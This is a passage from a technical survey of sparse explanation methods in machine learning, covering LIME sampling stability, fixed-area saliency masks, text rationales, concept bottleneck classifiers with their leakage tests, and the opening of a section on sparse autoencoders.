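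The risk depends mainly on the gap in effect size between the last feature on the list and the first one left off. The table gives the chance that the weaker of the two gets the larger estimated effect, using the packages' default sample sizes and equal closeness weights. It assumes that the two are independent on/off features and that the variation the linear model misses has a standard deviation of 0.2.

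| Altered inputs | Default in | Effects differ by 0.02 | Effects differ by 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | Captum | 43% | 48% |
| 1,000 | lime, for images | 13% | 39% |
| 5,000 | lime, for tables | 0.6% | 27% |

Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) developed *S-LIME* to deal with this problem. It uses a statistical test to check whether the leading candidate for the next feature on the list is reliably ahead of the runner-up. If not, it runs the model on more altered inputs. The number of inputs needed grows with the inverse square of the gap between the two candidates. In the example above, reducing the chance of a wrong order to 5% takes about 2,200 altered inputs for a gap of 0.02 and about 35,000 for a gap of 0.005.

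Drawing more samples cannot settle an exact tie between features. If twenty words have the same effect and the explanation is limited to ten, two runs will share five words on average, even though both lists fit the model equally well. The lime package allows users to fix the random seed, which makes the two lists identical, but the choice of words is still arbitrary. Running LIME with several seeds and counting how often each feature appears would reveal the tie.

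When there are few features, the software can run every combination of them instead of sampling. The Captum tutorial runs all 16 combinations of its four segments. Twelve on/off features have 4,096 combinations, fewer than the 5,000 samples that lime uses by default for tabular data.

Changing the number of features kept can also make the list more stable. For prediction B from the earlier examples, keeping three features puts the cutoff between two nearly equal coefficients, which sampling noise often reorders. Keeping five puts it between 0.36 and 0.02, and the same five features appear almost every time with the same amount of noise.

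## Masks over pixels and words: from a size penalty to a fixed area

LIME's explanations of images can contain only whole superpixels, while a mask gives each pixel its own value between 0 and 1. A value of 1 leaves the pixel unchanged, and 0 blurs it or replaces it with a neutral colour. An optimiser adjusts these values to find the region needed for the model's prediction. Masks over text work similarly, with words in place of pixels. For both images and text, researchers first penalised the size of the mask and later found ways to set it directly.

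### A price per pixel

Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, fit a separate mask to each image. In one version, they look for a small region that is enough to keep the model's score for a class high:

minimise λ‖m‖₁ − f(m)

Here m is the mask and f(m) is the score for the masked image. In the other version, Fong and Vedaldi look for a small region whose removal makes the score fall sharply, penalising the amount deleted. Without further restrictions, the optimiser tends to exploit quirks of the network. For one photograph, it drew sharp patterns in the sky instead of deleting the pole in the picture. To prevent this, they also penalise abrupt changes between neighbouring mask values and apply the mask with small random shifts.

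When every mask value is 0 or 1, the L1 norm equals the number of pixels kept. The penalty then causes no shrinkage, but it still adds a fixed amount per pixel, so the area varies from image to image. That amount can be very small. For most of their pictures, Fong and Vedaldi used the deletion version with a λ of 0.0001 and a mask of 28 by 28 cells. With these settings, the method can delete up to 100 more cells, or 13% of the picture, to lower the class probability by one percentage point. In other experiments they used a λ of 0.001, which reduces the 100 cells to ten.

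In *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019) criticise this objective because the score, the area and the smoothness of the mask have no common unit. Suppose the mask for one photograph keeps 10% of the pixels and gives a score of 12, while the mask for another keeps 30% and gives a score of 14. It is unclear whether the model's response to the second photograph depends on a larger region or the optimisation just resulted in a different trade-off between area and score. Fong and Vedaldi also noticed that their method did not highlight very small objects, which they attributed to the size and smoothness terms.

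### Fixing the area

Fong and colleagues instead fix the area a in advance, as a fraction of the image, and look for the mask of that size with the highest score. They build every mask from smooth, overlapping blobs, so they don't need a smoothness penalty.

Fixing the sum of the mask values would not be enough. With four pixels and an area of 50%, the values should add up to 2, but a mask of (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) also meets that condition and selects nothing. Fong and colleagues therefore sort the values and compare them with the sorted values of a perfect mask. For a mask of (0.9, 0.2, 0.6, 0.1), the calculation is:

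1. Sort the values from smallest to largest, which gives (0.1, 0.2, 0.6, 0.9).
2. Write down the target for a 50% area, (0, 0, 1, 1).
3. Add up the squared differences, 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.16 + 0.01 = 0.22.

The optimiser subtracts λ times this number from the score. The uniform mask has a penalty of 1, so it now scores much worse. The penalty pushes the two largest values towards 1 and the others towards 0, much like top-k thresholding applied gradually during the search.

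This objective still contains a λ, but it no longer sets the size of the mask. Fong and colleagues make λ as large as the computation allows, starting at 300 and doubling it twice, so that the mask's area almost exactly matches the target. Increasing λ further has little effect on the result.

They repeat the search for areas of 5%, 10%, 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, and report the smallest one that scores at least as high as the full image. This area varies between images, but it now has a clear meaning. For a picture of a porcupine, keeping about 15% gave a higher score than the whole image, and blurring the best 20% lowered the score about as much as blurring everything.

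The same method can select units inside a network. Fong and colleagues applied it to an image classifier layer with 528 channels, each of which responds to a particular kind of pattern, and set the budget as a number of channels. For one image, 25 channels were enough to preserve the score.

### How well fixed-area masks work

A larger mask should preserve at least as much of the score as a smaller one. Fong and colleagues found that this held for 98.45% of the images in the ImageNet validation set. However, they compared only areas below the smallest sufficient one. If the smallest sufficient area was 5% or 10%, the six-area grid left nothing to compare and the image passed automatically.

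They also checked whether the highest point of a heat map fell on the right object, using two datasets and two networks. Their method came first in one of the four combinations and second or third in the others. This is only indirect evidence for fixing the area, because they made each heat map by adding up masks of four sizes.

A fixed area does not guarantee a unique region. *Generating visual explanations from deep networks using implicit neural representations* (2025) notes that the 2019 method computes the mask for each area separately, so the 10% mask may not contain the 5% mask. The paper trains a single network that takes the desired area as an input, which makes the masks change more smoothly and brings their actual areas closer to the requested ones. But different starting weights sometimes produced plausible masks for the same image that did not overlap. A single mask can therefore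 show that a region is sufficient without showing that the model needs it.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a taxonomy of explanation methods from July 2026, still presents the hard area constraint as the way to avoid sensitivity to λ. *Extremal Contours* (2025) supports both a size penalty and a target area. By default, it adjusts the area weight automatically to find the smallest region that preserves the network's internal representation of the image. It can instead add a penalty proportional to the absolute difference between the actual area and a target. If enlarging the region by one percentage point would improve the rest of the objective by 0.02, any penalty above 0.02 per point keeps the area on target. A developer can vary the target to plot fidelity against area instead of relying on one mask.

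Size penalties are still used. *Are Compact Rationales Free?* (2026) trains a selector to pick tiles from very large pathology slides, with a small penalty to control how much it selects. Other terms in the objective require the chosen tiles to support the diagnosis and the remaining tiles not to.

### A price per word

In text classification, the selected words are called a rationale. *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025) distinguishes masks fitted to an existing model from rationales that a model learns to produce during training. The methods below, up to L2X, are the second kind, and their classifiers see only the selected words.

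Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, train two networks together. A generator selects words, and an encoder makes the prediction from them. The generator's selection z has a 1 for each chosen word and a 0 for each other word, and the training objective adds a penalty to the prediction error:

λ₁ × (number of selected words) + λ₂ × (number of switches between selected and unselected)

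The second term penalises scattered words more than phrases. Lei and colleagues set λ₂ to twice λ₁, so adding a word to the end of a selected phrase adds λ₁ to the penalty, while selecting an isolated word in the middle of a text adds 5λ₁.

They tested the method on beer reviews, which average 145 words and rate aspects such as appearance and smell. They tried λ₁ values of 0.0002, 0.0003 and 0.0004 and looked for rationales that were neither too long nor too short. The chosen models selected about 14% of the words for appearance and 7% for smell. Of the words selected for appearance, 96% came from sentences that annotators had marked as describing it.

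These penalty strengths did not carry over to another task. To find similar questions on a technical support forum, Lei and colleagues used values between 0.008 and 0.015, which are 20 to 75 times as large. The rationales in their main comparison still ranged from about 10% to 33% of the text.

### Adjusting the price to reach a target

Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019), in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*, replace this manual tuning with a target share of the text, r. Their model gives each word a random gate that can be exactly 0, exactly 1 or in between. They can calculate the probability that each gate is zero, and therefore the expected share of selected words, R. Unlike the actual number of selected words, R changes smoothly with the network's parameters, so gradient descent can reduce it. The objective is

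prediction loss + λ(R − r)

The networks minimise this objective while λ, called a Lagrange multiplier, maximises it. With gradient steps, training works as follows:

1. Calculate the prediction loss and the expected share R for a batch of texts.
2. Hold λ fixed and adjust the networks to reduce the objective. A larger λ puts more pressure on them to select fewer words.
3. Change λ by a small step size times R − r. This raises the price of a word if the networks select too much and lowers it if they select too little.
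4. Repeat with the next batch. When R settles at r, λ stops changing.

Suppose the target is 10%, λ is 0.50 and the step size is 1. If the networks select 25% of the words, λ rises by 0.15 to 0.65. If the share then falls to 16%, λ rises to 0.71, and if it then drops to 8%, λ falls to 0.69. λ can also become negative, which rewards the networks for selecting more text.

This procedure fixes the average fraction of words kept across texts. All texts share the same λ, so once training ends it acts as an ordinary penalty per word. With a target of 10%, one review may keep 3% of its words and another 20%.

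The target also applies to the expected size of the selection, which can differ from its final size. After training, Bastings and colleagues use the most likely outcome for each gate. If each of 100 words had a 10% chance of selection, the expected number would be ten, but the final rationale would be empty because each word is more likely to be left out than selected. Training usually pushes the probabilities closer to 0 or 1, which makes the gap smaller.

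On the beer reviews, the method hit its targets of 13% and 7% to the nearest percentage point. Its selections were also more precise than those of a reimplementation of Lei and colleagues' method at the same lengths, for example 90% against 81% for palate. The two methods differ in both the type of gate and the way they control length, so this comparison does not show that the multiplier improved precision. In another task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, the model used 8.5% of the links between words, against a target of 10%. Its accuracy was 85.5%, compared with 86.5% when it could use all the links.

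The multiplier also works only if the model responds smoothly to it. When Bastings and colleagues tried it with the earlier method's all-or-nothing gates, training became unstable and the model sometimes selected every word.

### Cutting every text to the same share

In *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020) introduce FRESH, a method that trains the selection and the prediction separately. FRESH first trains an ordinary classifier and scores each word using the classifier's attention or gradients. It then keeps either the top k words or the highest-scoring passage of k consecutive words, and trains a new classifier on the shortened texts alone.

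The final step is similar to refitting, since the second classifier is trained on only the selected words. The rationale is therefore guaranteed to contain everything this classifier used, but it may still be a poor explanation of the first classifier, whose scores only helped to choose the words.

Jain and colleagues set k as a share of each text, between 10% and 30% depending on the dataset. The number of words to read can still vary widely. A 20% share of a typical 17-word sentence in one dataset is about three words, while a 30% share of a typical 728-word film review is about 218.

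They also tried applying the cut across a whole dataset, so that some texts could keep more than others. This performed about as well as cutting each text separately, which suggests that the stricter per-text limit reduced accuracy only slightly on these tasks. Jain and colleagues report that versions of FRESH predicted better than the jointly trained methods. For the comparison, they changed Lei and colleagues' length penalty to apply only above a desired share, which makes the target a soft upper limit.

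Later methods still use different types of control. *Enhancing the Rationale-Input Alignment for Self-explaining Rationalization* (2023) and *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* (2025) both use a penalty that pulls the selected share of the input towards a chosen level. *Text Rationalization for Robust Causal Effect Estimation* (2025) lists several options, including a target share and plain size penalties.

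*Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) still tunes a penalty and sets no target for how much text to select. For the correct class, the penalty is 0.2 times the square of the average mask value plus 0.001 times the average itself. The added penalty for selecting slightly more text is about twice as high when 20% is already selected as when 10% is, which discourages very long rationales.

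### Learning to select k features

L2X, introduced in *Learning to Explain* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2018), selects the same number of features for every input. It trains one network to choose features for any input to an existing model, and a second to predict the model's output from those features alone. The two networks learn together. The aim is to maximise the mutual information between the chosen features and the model's output, which measures how much the features reduce uncertainty about the output. Once trained, L2X needs only one pass through the first network per explanation, which makes it much faster than LIME or Kernel SHAP.

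The user chooses k before training. During training, L2X approximates drawing k features at random, one at a time, where higher-scoring features are more likely to be drawn and duplicates count once. To produce an explanation, it takes the k highest-scoring features. The two stages can therefore use different numbers of features. For example, if k is 10 and ten words have equal scores while all the others have almost none, the ten draws find about 6.5 different words on average, but the explanation lists all ten.

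Because k is part of the training, changing it means training a new explainer. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *An Additive Instance-wise Approach to Multi-class Model Interpretation*, did this for three text classifiers. They measured how often a classifier made the same prediction from the selected words as from the full text:

| Dataset | k = 5 | k = 10 | k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 83.4% | 84.8% | 84.1% |
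| Hate speech | 70.2% | 75.3% | 82.9% |
| News topics | 85.8% | 90.1% | 88.8% |

Agreement was lower with 20 words than with 10 on two of the three datasets. The drops are small but larger than the variation that Vo and colleagues report between training runs. Extra words can lower agreement if they point to a different class.

The selected words also changed with k. For an enthusiastic review of a dance show, L2X selected "amazing" with k = 5, left it out with k = 10 and ranked it ninth with k = 20. For a news story about Yahoo, "phones" and "online" were the top two words with k = 10. With k = 20, "phones" ranked eighteenth and "online" was not selected.

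Vo and colleagues consider these changes a flaw, but some could be legitimate because the best pair of features need not include the best single feature, as in the earlier example where an irrelevant feature resembled the sum of two real ones. Dropping a word from a longer list is harder to defend when the longer list also matches the classifier less often. The individual examples also aren't enough to tell the effect of k from the randomness of training a new network. Training several explainers with the same k would show how much the lists vary from that randomness alone.

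Their own method, AIM, learns a weight for every word without fixing k, using a penalty to keep the weights sparse. It then ranks the words once and cuts the list at the requested length, so the top five are always among the top ten. Its agreement with the classifier rose with k on all three datasets, from 99.0% to 99.9% for film reviews. A developer could also keep L2X's lists consistent by training it once with k = 20 and shortening its ranking in the same way. However, the first five words might be worse than those from an explainer trained to choose five.

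## Concept bottleneck classifiers: how much the undisplayed concepts matter

LIME and Kernel SHAP explain a classifier from the outside. A concept bottleneck classifier makes the explanation part of its own calculation. It first scores an image on a list of named concepts, such as "orange legs" or "a yellow head", and then turns those scores into a score for each class c:

score of c = b_c + Σⱼ W_cj gⱼ

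Here gⱼ is the image's score on concept j, W_cj is the weight of that concept for class c, and b_c is a constant. The classifier predicts the class with the highest score. Each concept's contribution is its weight times its score, and the contributions and the constant add up exactly to the class score. (The step from pixels to concept scores is still an ordinary neural network, as hard to follow as any other.)

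Developers usually rescale the concept scores to have mean zero and variance one. A negative score then means the image shows less of the concept than average, and explanations list the concept with "NOT" in front of it, as in "NOT a yellow head".

Thousands of concepts can contribute to a class, so explanations tend to show the five largest contributions and combine the others in a line such as "sum of other concepts". How much that line hides depends on how the developer trained the final layer.

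### Tuning the penalty in Label-free CBM

Early concept bottleneck models needed people to label the concepts in the training images. Oikarinen, Das and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, removed that step. The language model GPT-3 lists visual features for each class, and CLIP, a model that measures how well a text matches an image, provides the training signal for the concept scores. The final layer then minimises

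Σ (cross-entropy loss) + λ[(1 − α)½‖W‖² + α‖W‖₁]

The cross-entropy loss is high when the classifier gives the correct class a low probability. The penalty in brackets is the elastic net, which combines the L1 norm with the squared penalty of ridge regression. Here α = 0.99, so the penalty is almost pure L1. For a weight of 1, the L1 part pulls the weight towards zero with strength 0.99λ, and the squared part with strength 0.01λ.

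Even that small squared part can split the weight equally between two concepts with identical scores, as in the earlier ridge regression example. Two synonyms can then both rank below a less important concept. To reduce this risk, Label-free CBM deletes any concept whose text is too similar to one already on the list.

Oikarinen and colleagues chose λ for each model so that 25 to 35 weights per class were nonzero. The number of concepts ranged from 128 for CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, to 4,505 for ImageNet, where about 0.7% of the weights were nonzero. CUB, which has pictures of 200 bird species, had 211 concepts and appears in most of the experiments below. Accuracy was 74.3% on CUB, compared with 76.7% for the original network, and 72.0% on ImageNet, compared with 76.1%.

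These classifiers keep most of the accuracy, but a list of the top five concepts leaves out at least 20 others that affect a typical class's score.

### Training to a chosen average

Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, define the number of effective concepts (NEC) as the average number of nonzero weights per class:

NEC = (number of nonzero entries in W) / (number of classes)

Their procedure for reaching a target NEC combines a penalty with a cut:

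1. Start with a penalty strong enough to give the sparsest layer, λmax.
2. Fit the layer at 50 penalty strengths, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale from λmax down to λmax/500, so that each is about 12% weaker than the last.
3. Choose the layer whose NEC is closest to the target.
4. Delete the smallest weights until the NEC matches the target exactly.

With 200 classes and a target NEC of 5, the final layer has 1,000 nonzero weights. If the closest layer on the path has 1,040, the last step deletes the 40 smallest. Deleting weights can't raise the NEC, so the layer chosen from the path must have an NEC of at least 5.

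The penalty does most of the shortening during training, while the other weights can still adjust. The final cut removes only a small remainder, but the weights that are kept are not refit afterward, so they stay shrunk by the penalty.

### Cutting to five concepts after training

To test whether a list of the top five concepts is enough to explain a decision, Srivastava and colleagues took four trained classifiers for CUB and kept only the five weights with the largest magnitude in each class. They then counted how many predictions changed.

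| Classifier | How the final layer was trained | Predictions changed by the cut |
|---|---|---|
| VLG-CBM | to an NEC of 5 | 0.12% |
| Label-free CBM | penalty, no NEC target | 49.21% |
| LaBo | no NEC target | 81.40% |
| LM4CV | every concept linked to every class | 98.34% |

Keeping only the top five concepts changed roughly seven of VLG-CBM's predictions and 2,850 of Label-free CBM's, out of about 5,790 test images. In the three classifiers without an NEC target, the concepts outside the top five often determine the prediction.

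VLG-CBM already had an average of five weights per class, so the test could remove weights only from its classes with more than five. The test therefore doesn't show that VLG-CBM has better concepts. A fairer test would start all four classifiers from the same NEC and then remove weights.

For one picture of a bird, the explanations from Label-free CBM, LaBo and LM4CV all omit concepts that together contribute a lot. Label-free CBM's five largest contributions add up to 7.1, and the remaining concepts contribute another 4.2. LaBo's top five concepts contribute 0.02 each, while the rest add up to 41.25. In LM4CV, the four largest contributions are each between 89 and 101, but the undisplayed concepts add up to −171.5, so the explanation leaves out most of the evidence against the class.

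An explanation of a single picture ranks concepts by contribution, but the pruning test ranks them by weight, and the two rankings can differ. The test therefore measures the loss from shortening the classifier, which is only a rough estimate of the loss from shortening an individual explanation.

Training the classifier to use only a few concepts lets the explanation show all of them, but it can reduce accuracy. Label-free CBM's accuracy on CUB falls from 74.3% with 25 to 35 concepts per class to 53.5% at an NEC of 5. The smaller weights contributed to its accuracy, so a developer who wants a short list has to either leave them out of the explanation or accept a less accurate classifier.

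### Accuracy with five concepts per class

Srivastava and colleagues compared the methods at an NEC of 5, using image features from CLIP. They also included a baseline whose "concepts" are meaningless random combinations of those features.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random concepts | 67.6% | 29.5% | 18.0% | 25.4% |
| LM4CV | 53.7% | 14.6% | 3.8% | 3.6% |
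| LaBo | 78.7% | 44.8% | 24.3% | 42.0% |
| Label-free CBM | 84.1% | 56.5% | 52.9% | 31.4% |
| VLG-CBM | 88.6% | 65.7% | 59.7% | 60.4% |

LM4CV does worse than random concepts because its final layer links every concept to every class. At an NEC of 5, it therefore has only five concepts in total to distinguish all 200 bird classes, while the other methods can use a different five for each class.

The random baseline tests for information leakage, in which concept scores carry information about the class that is unrelated to the concepts' names. A classifier that is accurate with meaningless concepts must get its accuracy from something other than their meaning.

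Srivastava and colleagues prove that this is easy when the final layer can use every concept. Suppose an ordinary classifier computes a class score as wᵀz + b from d image features z, and let v be the variance of the features in the direction where they vary most. With k random concepts, the best linear layer reproduces that score with an expected squared error of at most

v(1 − k/d)‖w‖²

for k below d, and zero for k of d or more. The reason is geometric. On average, k random directions capture a share k/d of the squared length of any vector w, and only the rest of w contributes to the error. For a network with 512 features, 256 random concepts halve the bound, and 512 reproduce the original classifier exactly.

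Limiting each class to a few concepts makes it harder for random concepts to score well, but doesn't always prevent it. When Srivastava and colleagues repeated the CUB experiment with features from ResNet-18, an image network trained on the same bird species, random concepts reached 68.9% at an NEC of 5, compared with 53.5% for Label-free CBM and 75.8% for VLG-CBM. Random concepts probably did well because the network's features already separate the 200 species so well that 512 random combinations of them usually include five that suit a given class. The accuracy of a short explanation therefore means little without a random baseline that uses the same features.

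### Class labels disguised as concepts

VLG-CBM's own concepts leak too. VLG-CBM uses an object detector to find concepts in the training images, but it looks for each concept only in images of the classes for which the language model suggested it. If the language model suggested "long slender beak" for only one species, the training data mark it as present only in pictures of that species, so learning the concept is nearly the same as learning to recognise the species.

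In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) replaced every concept name in VLG-CBM with a random phrase such as "bird pizza". The model still came close to the original network's accuracy on CUB with only one or two concepts per prediction. When they changed the procedure to look for every concept in every image, accuracy dropped substantially for both real and random names, and shorter explanations again meant lower accuracy.

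This changes how to interpret the 0.12% in the pruning test. VLG-CBM needs so few concepts partly because a single one can stand in for the class. Short lists are easy to achieve if each concept is effectively a species label, and neither NEC nor the pruning test can detect this.

De Santis and colleagues' own method, M-CBM, uses a sparse autoencoder to extract patterns that the original network has learned. A language model that can process images then names these concepts and labels about 1,000 images for each, chosen without regard to which class suggested the concept. In a comparison on CUB in which about five concepts accounted for 95% of a class score, M-CBM reached 73.7% accuracy, compared with 69.1% for the corrected version of VLG-CBM and 58.1% for Label-free CBM. M-CBM also leaks information when explanations are longer. With ten or more concepts, it was about as accurate as a version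 trained on random words.

### What an average per class leaves out

An NEC of 5 is an average across classes, so some classes can have more than five concepts and others fewer. If three classes have two nonzero weights each and a fourth has 14, the NEC is 5. In VLG-CBM's classifiers for birds and for places, most classes had about five, but a few used more. Deleting the smallest weights in the whole layer fixes the total but not the number in each class. Tuning one λ for many explanations has the same problem.

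A strict limit would change very few of VLG-CBM's predictions. The pruning test, which kept at most five weights in every class, changed only 0.12% of them. A developer who promises users at most five concepts could make that pruning permanent.

The average is also more restrictive when there are few classes. With three classes, an NEC of 5 allows at most 15 concepts in the whole classifier. De Santis and colleagues argue that this is too few for classes that vary widely in appearance. A pineapple may be growing in a field or peeled on a plate, and the classifier may need different concepts for the two pictures even if each picture needs only a few.

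They propose counting the concepts that matter in each image instead. Their measure, the number of contributing concepts (NCC), works as follows for one image and one class:

1. Multiply each concept's score by its weight and take the absolute value.
2. Sort the results from largest to smallest.
3. Count how many it takes to reach a chosen share of the total, usually 95%.

The NCC is the average of this count over all images and classes. If the contributions are 5, 3, −1.5, 0.3 and 0.2, their absolute values add up to 10 and the first three make up 9.5, so the count is three, whereas the NEC would include all five. Taking absolute values also prevents large hidden contributions from cancelling. A "sum of other concepts" of zero may mean that the other concepts don't matter, or that strong evidence for the class balances strong evidence against it.

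If the required share is 100%, the NCC equals the NEC, as long as no concept score is exactly zero. At 95%, it lets a classifier keep more concepts overall:

| Dataset | Classes | Accuracy at NEC 5 | Accuracy at NCC 5 | Original network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 200 | 72.5% | 73.7% | 76.7% |
| Skin lesions | 7 | 69.4% | 72.8% | 79.4% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 71.2% | 72.2% | 76.2% |

The gain is largest for the skin lesion classifier, as expected given its few classes. It used 29 concepts at an NEC of 5 and 47 at an NCC of 5.

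The remaining 5% can change the predicted class when two scores are close. If each class has absolute contributions that sum to 10, the omitted concepts can change each score by up to 0.5 and the gap between them by up to 1. A list that covers 95% of both scores therefore guarantees the result only if the gap is larger than 1. De Santis and colleagues control the NCC by tuning λ, but the NCC is an average, so an individual image can need many more than five concepts.

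### How many concepts affect one decision

The classifier picks the class with the highest score, so a prediction depends on the scores of all the classes. *Selective Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* (Schrodi, Schur and colleagues, 2025) therefore counts every concept that has a nonzero score for the image and a nonzero weight for at least one class. By this measure, VLG-CBM at an NEC of 5 uses an average of 3,019 concepts per ImageNet image, about 70% of those available. Label-free CBM uses 4,238, or 94%.

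These figures follow from the size of the layer. With 1,000 classes and five nonzero weights per class, the layer has 5,000 nonzero weights spread over thousands of concepts. A concept absent from the image still contributes, because its score is almost never exactly zero.

Few people would want to check all 3,019 concepts. Explaining why the classifier chose "limousine" over "minibus" requires only the concepts with weights for those two classes, about ten at an NEC of 5. The full set matters for verifying the whole decision, including why none of the other 998 classes won.

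To reduce that number, Schrodi and colleagues select concepts separately for each image, before the final layer. They discover the concepts by breaking the original network's features into recurring patterns, and score an image by how closely its features match each pattern. A selector then subtracts a learned offset from each score and sets most of the results to zero. They compared three types of selector:

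| Selector on ImageNet | Control | Average active concepts per image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3,000 | 79.8% |
| ReLU | elastic-net penalty on the selected scores | about 48 | 79.1% |
| JumpReLU | penalty on the number of selected concepts | about 43 | 79.5% |
| Top-k | fixed budget of 42 | 42 | 79.3% |

The ReLU selector subtracts a cutoff from each score and sets negative results to zero, so it shrinks the scores that survive. JumpReLU applies the same cutoff but leaves the surviving scores unchanged. Cutting the number of active concepts by more than 98% lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point with any of the three selectors. On CUB, the number of active concepts fell much less, with about a third still active for each bird.

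The selectors differ more in how easy they are to control than in accuracy. The number of active concepts depends only on k with top-k, but with the penalised selectors it also depends on the penalty on the final layer and on dropout, a training technique that randomly switches concepts off. A developer who adjusts either setting to improve accuracy then has to tune the number of concepts again. An earlier version of the work, *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* (2024), used only the penalised ReLU selector, and the 2025 version uses top-k for its main examples.

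A small k also limits leakage. As Schrodi and colleagues reduced k, accuracy fell quickly with random concepts but stayed high over a much wider range of k with the discovered concepts.

### Sparsemax and hard truncation

In *Flexible Concept Bottleneck Model*, Du, Dou and colleagues (2025) shorten each class's list with sparsemax, which subtracts the same threshold from every weight and sets negative results to zero. For positive weights, this is soft thresholding, except that the threshold is whatever value makes the remaining weights add up to a fixed total, τ.

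Applying sparsemax with τ = 1 to the coefficients of predictions A and B from the earlier examples gives a threshold of 0.283 for A, which leaves three weights of 0.617, 0.317 and 0.067. The threshold for B is 0.202, which leaves five weights between 0.158 and 0.248. With τ = 0.5, A has two features and B still has five. Sparsemax therefore fixes the L1 norm, but the number of features depends on how evenly the weights are spread, as it does under an L1 penalty.

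Du and colleagues make τ a learnable parameter. They lower it during training until the NEC falls below 30, then let the optimiser adjust τ further. (They write in the main text that a higher τ gives fewer concepts, but in their algorithm it gives more.) The final NEC ranged from 23 to 30 across five datasets and two sets of image features, so the method came close to its target but did not match it exactly.

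They also tried replacing sparsemax with hard truncation to the 30 most effective concepts. With their larger image model, truncation reached 75.2% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 80.6% for sparsemax, and 65.2% on CIFAR-100, compared with 83.6%. Truncation was more accurate in two of the ten comparisons, by 0.7 points on a dataset of places and by less than 0.1 points on CIFAR-10.

The gap was much larger with concepts the classifier had never seen. Du and colleagues' classifier computes each weight from the concept's text, so a user can swap in a new list without retraining. With a new list for ImageNet, sparsemax reached 51.7% and truncation 15.1%.

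These results are evidence against forcing a network's weights down to 30 concepts, but not against top-k selection in general. Schrodi and colleagues' top-k selector was active throughout training and lost only half a percentage point of accuracy on ImageNet. It also removes concepts from an image, whereas forcing the weights down removes weights from a class.

### Dividing the concepts among branches

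Classifying in stages also reduces the number of concepts per class. Wang and Paschke (2026), in *Concept Flow Models*, arrange the classes in a tree, so a classifier might first separate animals from vehicles and then cats from dogs. Each branching point uses its own short list of concepts to assign a probability to each branch. The probability of a class is the product of the probabilities along its path, adjusted by a learned constant, so vehicle concepts no longer affect the choice between a cat and a dog.

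To choose the concepts for a branching point, Wang and Paschke fit an L1-penalised classifier, sum each concept's absolute weights over all classes, and keep the concepts with the largest sums. The penalty helps rank the concepts, and a separate budget sets how many are kept.

On CIFAR-10, the tree had an NEC of 6.9 and an accuracy of 91.6%. LaBo, which used the same pool of candidate concepts without a tree, had an NEC of 57.7 and an accuracy of 90.9%. On CUB, the tree reduced the NEC from 358 to 109 at about the same accuracy, but 109 concepts are still far too many to read. Wang and Paschke trained all these classifiers without a sparsity penalty, so the comparison shows that a tree shortens explanations, but not that it does so better than a tuned λ.

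The tree also reduced leakage. With random concepts, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 76.5% for the tree and 89.2% for a classifier without one. But chance accuracy on ten classes is 10%, so a tree that reaches 76.5% with about seven meaningless concepts per class is still using a lot of information that its explanations don't describe.

### Short lists of wrong concepts

Most of these studies can't check whether the listed concepts are in the picture, because nobody has labelled the images for those concepts. The CUB dataset is an exception, with human labels for 312 attributes such as wing colour. *Clarity* (Panousis and Marcos, 2026) uses those labels to compare ways of selecting concepts for each image.

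Panousis and Marcos's classifiers multiply each concept score by a gate between 0 and 1. One version penalises the size of the gates, as an L1 penalty does. Another penalises the expected number of open gates, using random gates similar to those Bastings and colleagues used for words. After training, Panousis and Marcos close every gate below a threshold and retrain the final layer on the remaining concepts. They choose the threshold that best balances short lists, correct concepts and accurate predictions.

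| Source of concept scores | Penalty on gates | Active concepts per image | Active concepts that are correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on the human labels | L1 | 23 | 44% | 71.2% |
| Network trained on the human labels | L0 | 56 | 33% | 73.5% |
| CLIP, without the labels | L1 | 6 | 18% | 58.7% |
| CLIP, without the labels | L0 | 51 | 15% | 76.6% |

The L0 versions are more accurate than the L1 versions, but their lists are longer. When Panousis and Marcos compared the methods at similar list lengths, the accuracies were also similar. The differences in the table therefore come largely from the number of active concepts and do not show that either penalty is better.

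The most accurate classifier in the table also has the lowest share of correct concepts. It identifies the species in three out of four pictures, but about 85% of the attributes it uses are wrong. The shortest list is hardly better, with about one in six attributes correct. Training on the human labels improved the concepts far more than changing the penalty did.

Panousis and Marcos also showed 50 people the active concepts for a series of images and asked whether they thought the model had classified each image correctly. People's average trust in a model correlated strongly (0.94) with the share of its concepts that were correct. It correlated only moderately with the length of the list, and negatively with the model's actual accuracy.

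## Sparse autoencoders: replacing the L1 penalty with top-k selection

A sparse autoencoder learns its features from a network's internal activations, and researchers work out afterwards what the features mean, whereas concept bottleneck classifiers usually start from a list of named concepts. Early sparse autoencoders used an L1 penalty to keep the number of active features low. Many now keep only the k largest feature activations at every training step, which sets the number directly and also changes which features the autoencoder learns.

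### Rewriting an activation as a short sum

At each layer, a language model represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a vector of numbers, called an activation. In GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, the vector has 768 entries, and single entries rarely have a clear meaning. A common hypothesis is that the network stores far more than 768 concepts as directions in this space, which works because only a few of them are present at any one token. A sparse autoencoder tries to find these directions by approximating each activation x as

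x ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ

Each dⱼ is a learned direction, zⱼ is the nonnegative activation of the corresponding latent, and b is a constant vector. The directions together form the dictionary, and they usually far outnumber the entries in x.

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, give the standard L1 version:

- Encoder: z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b) + b_enc)
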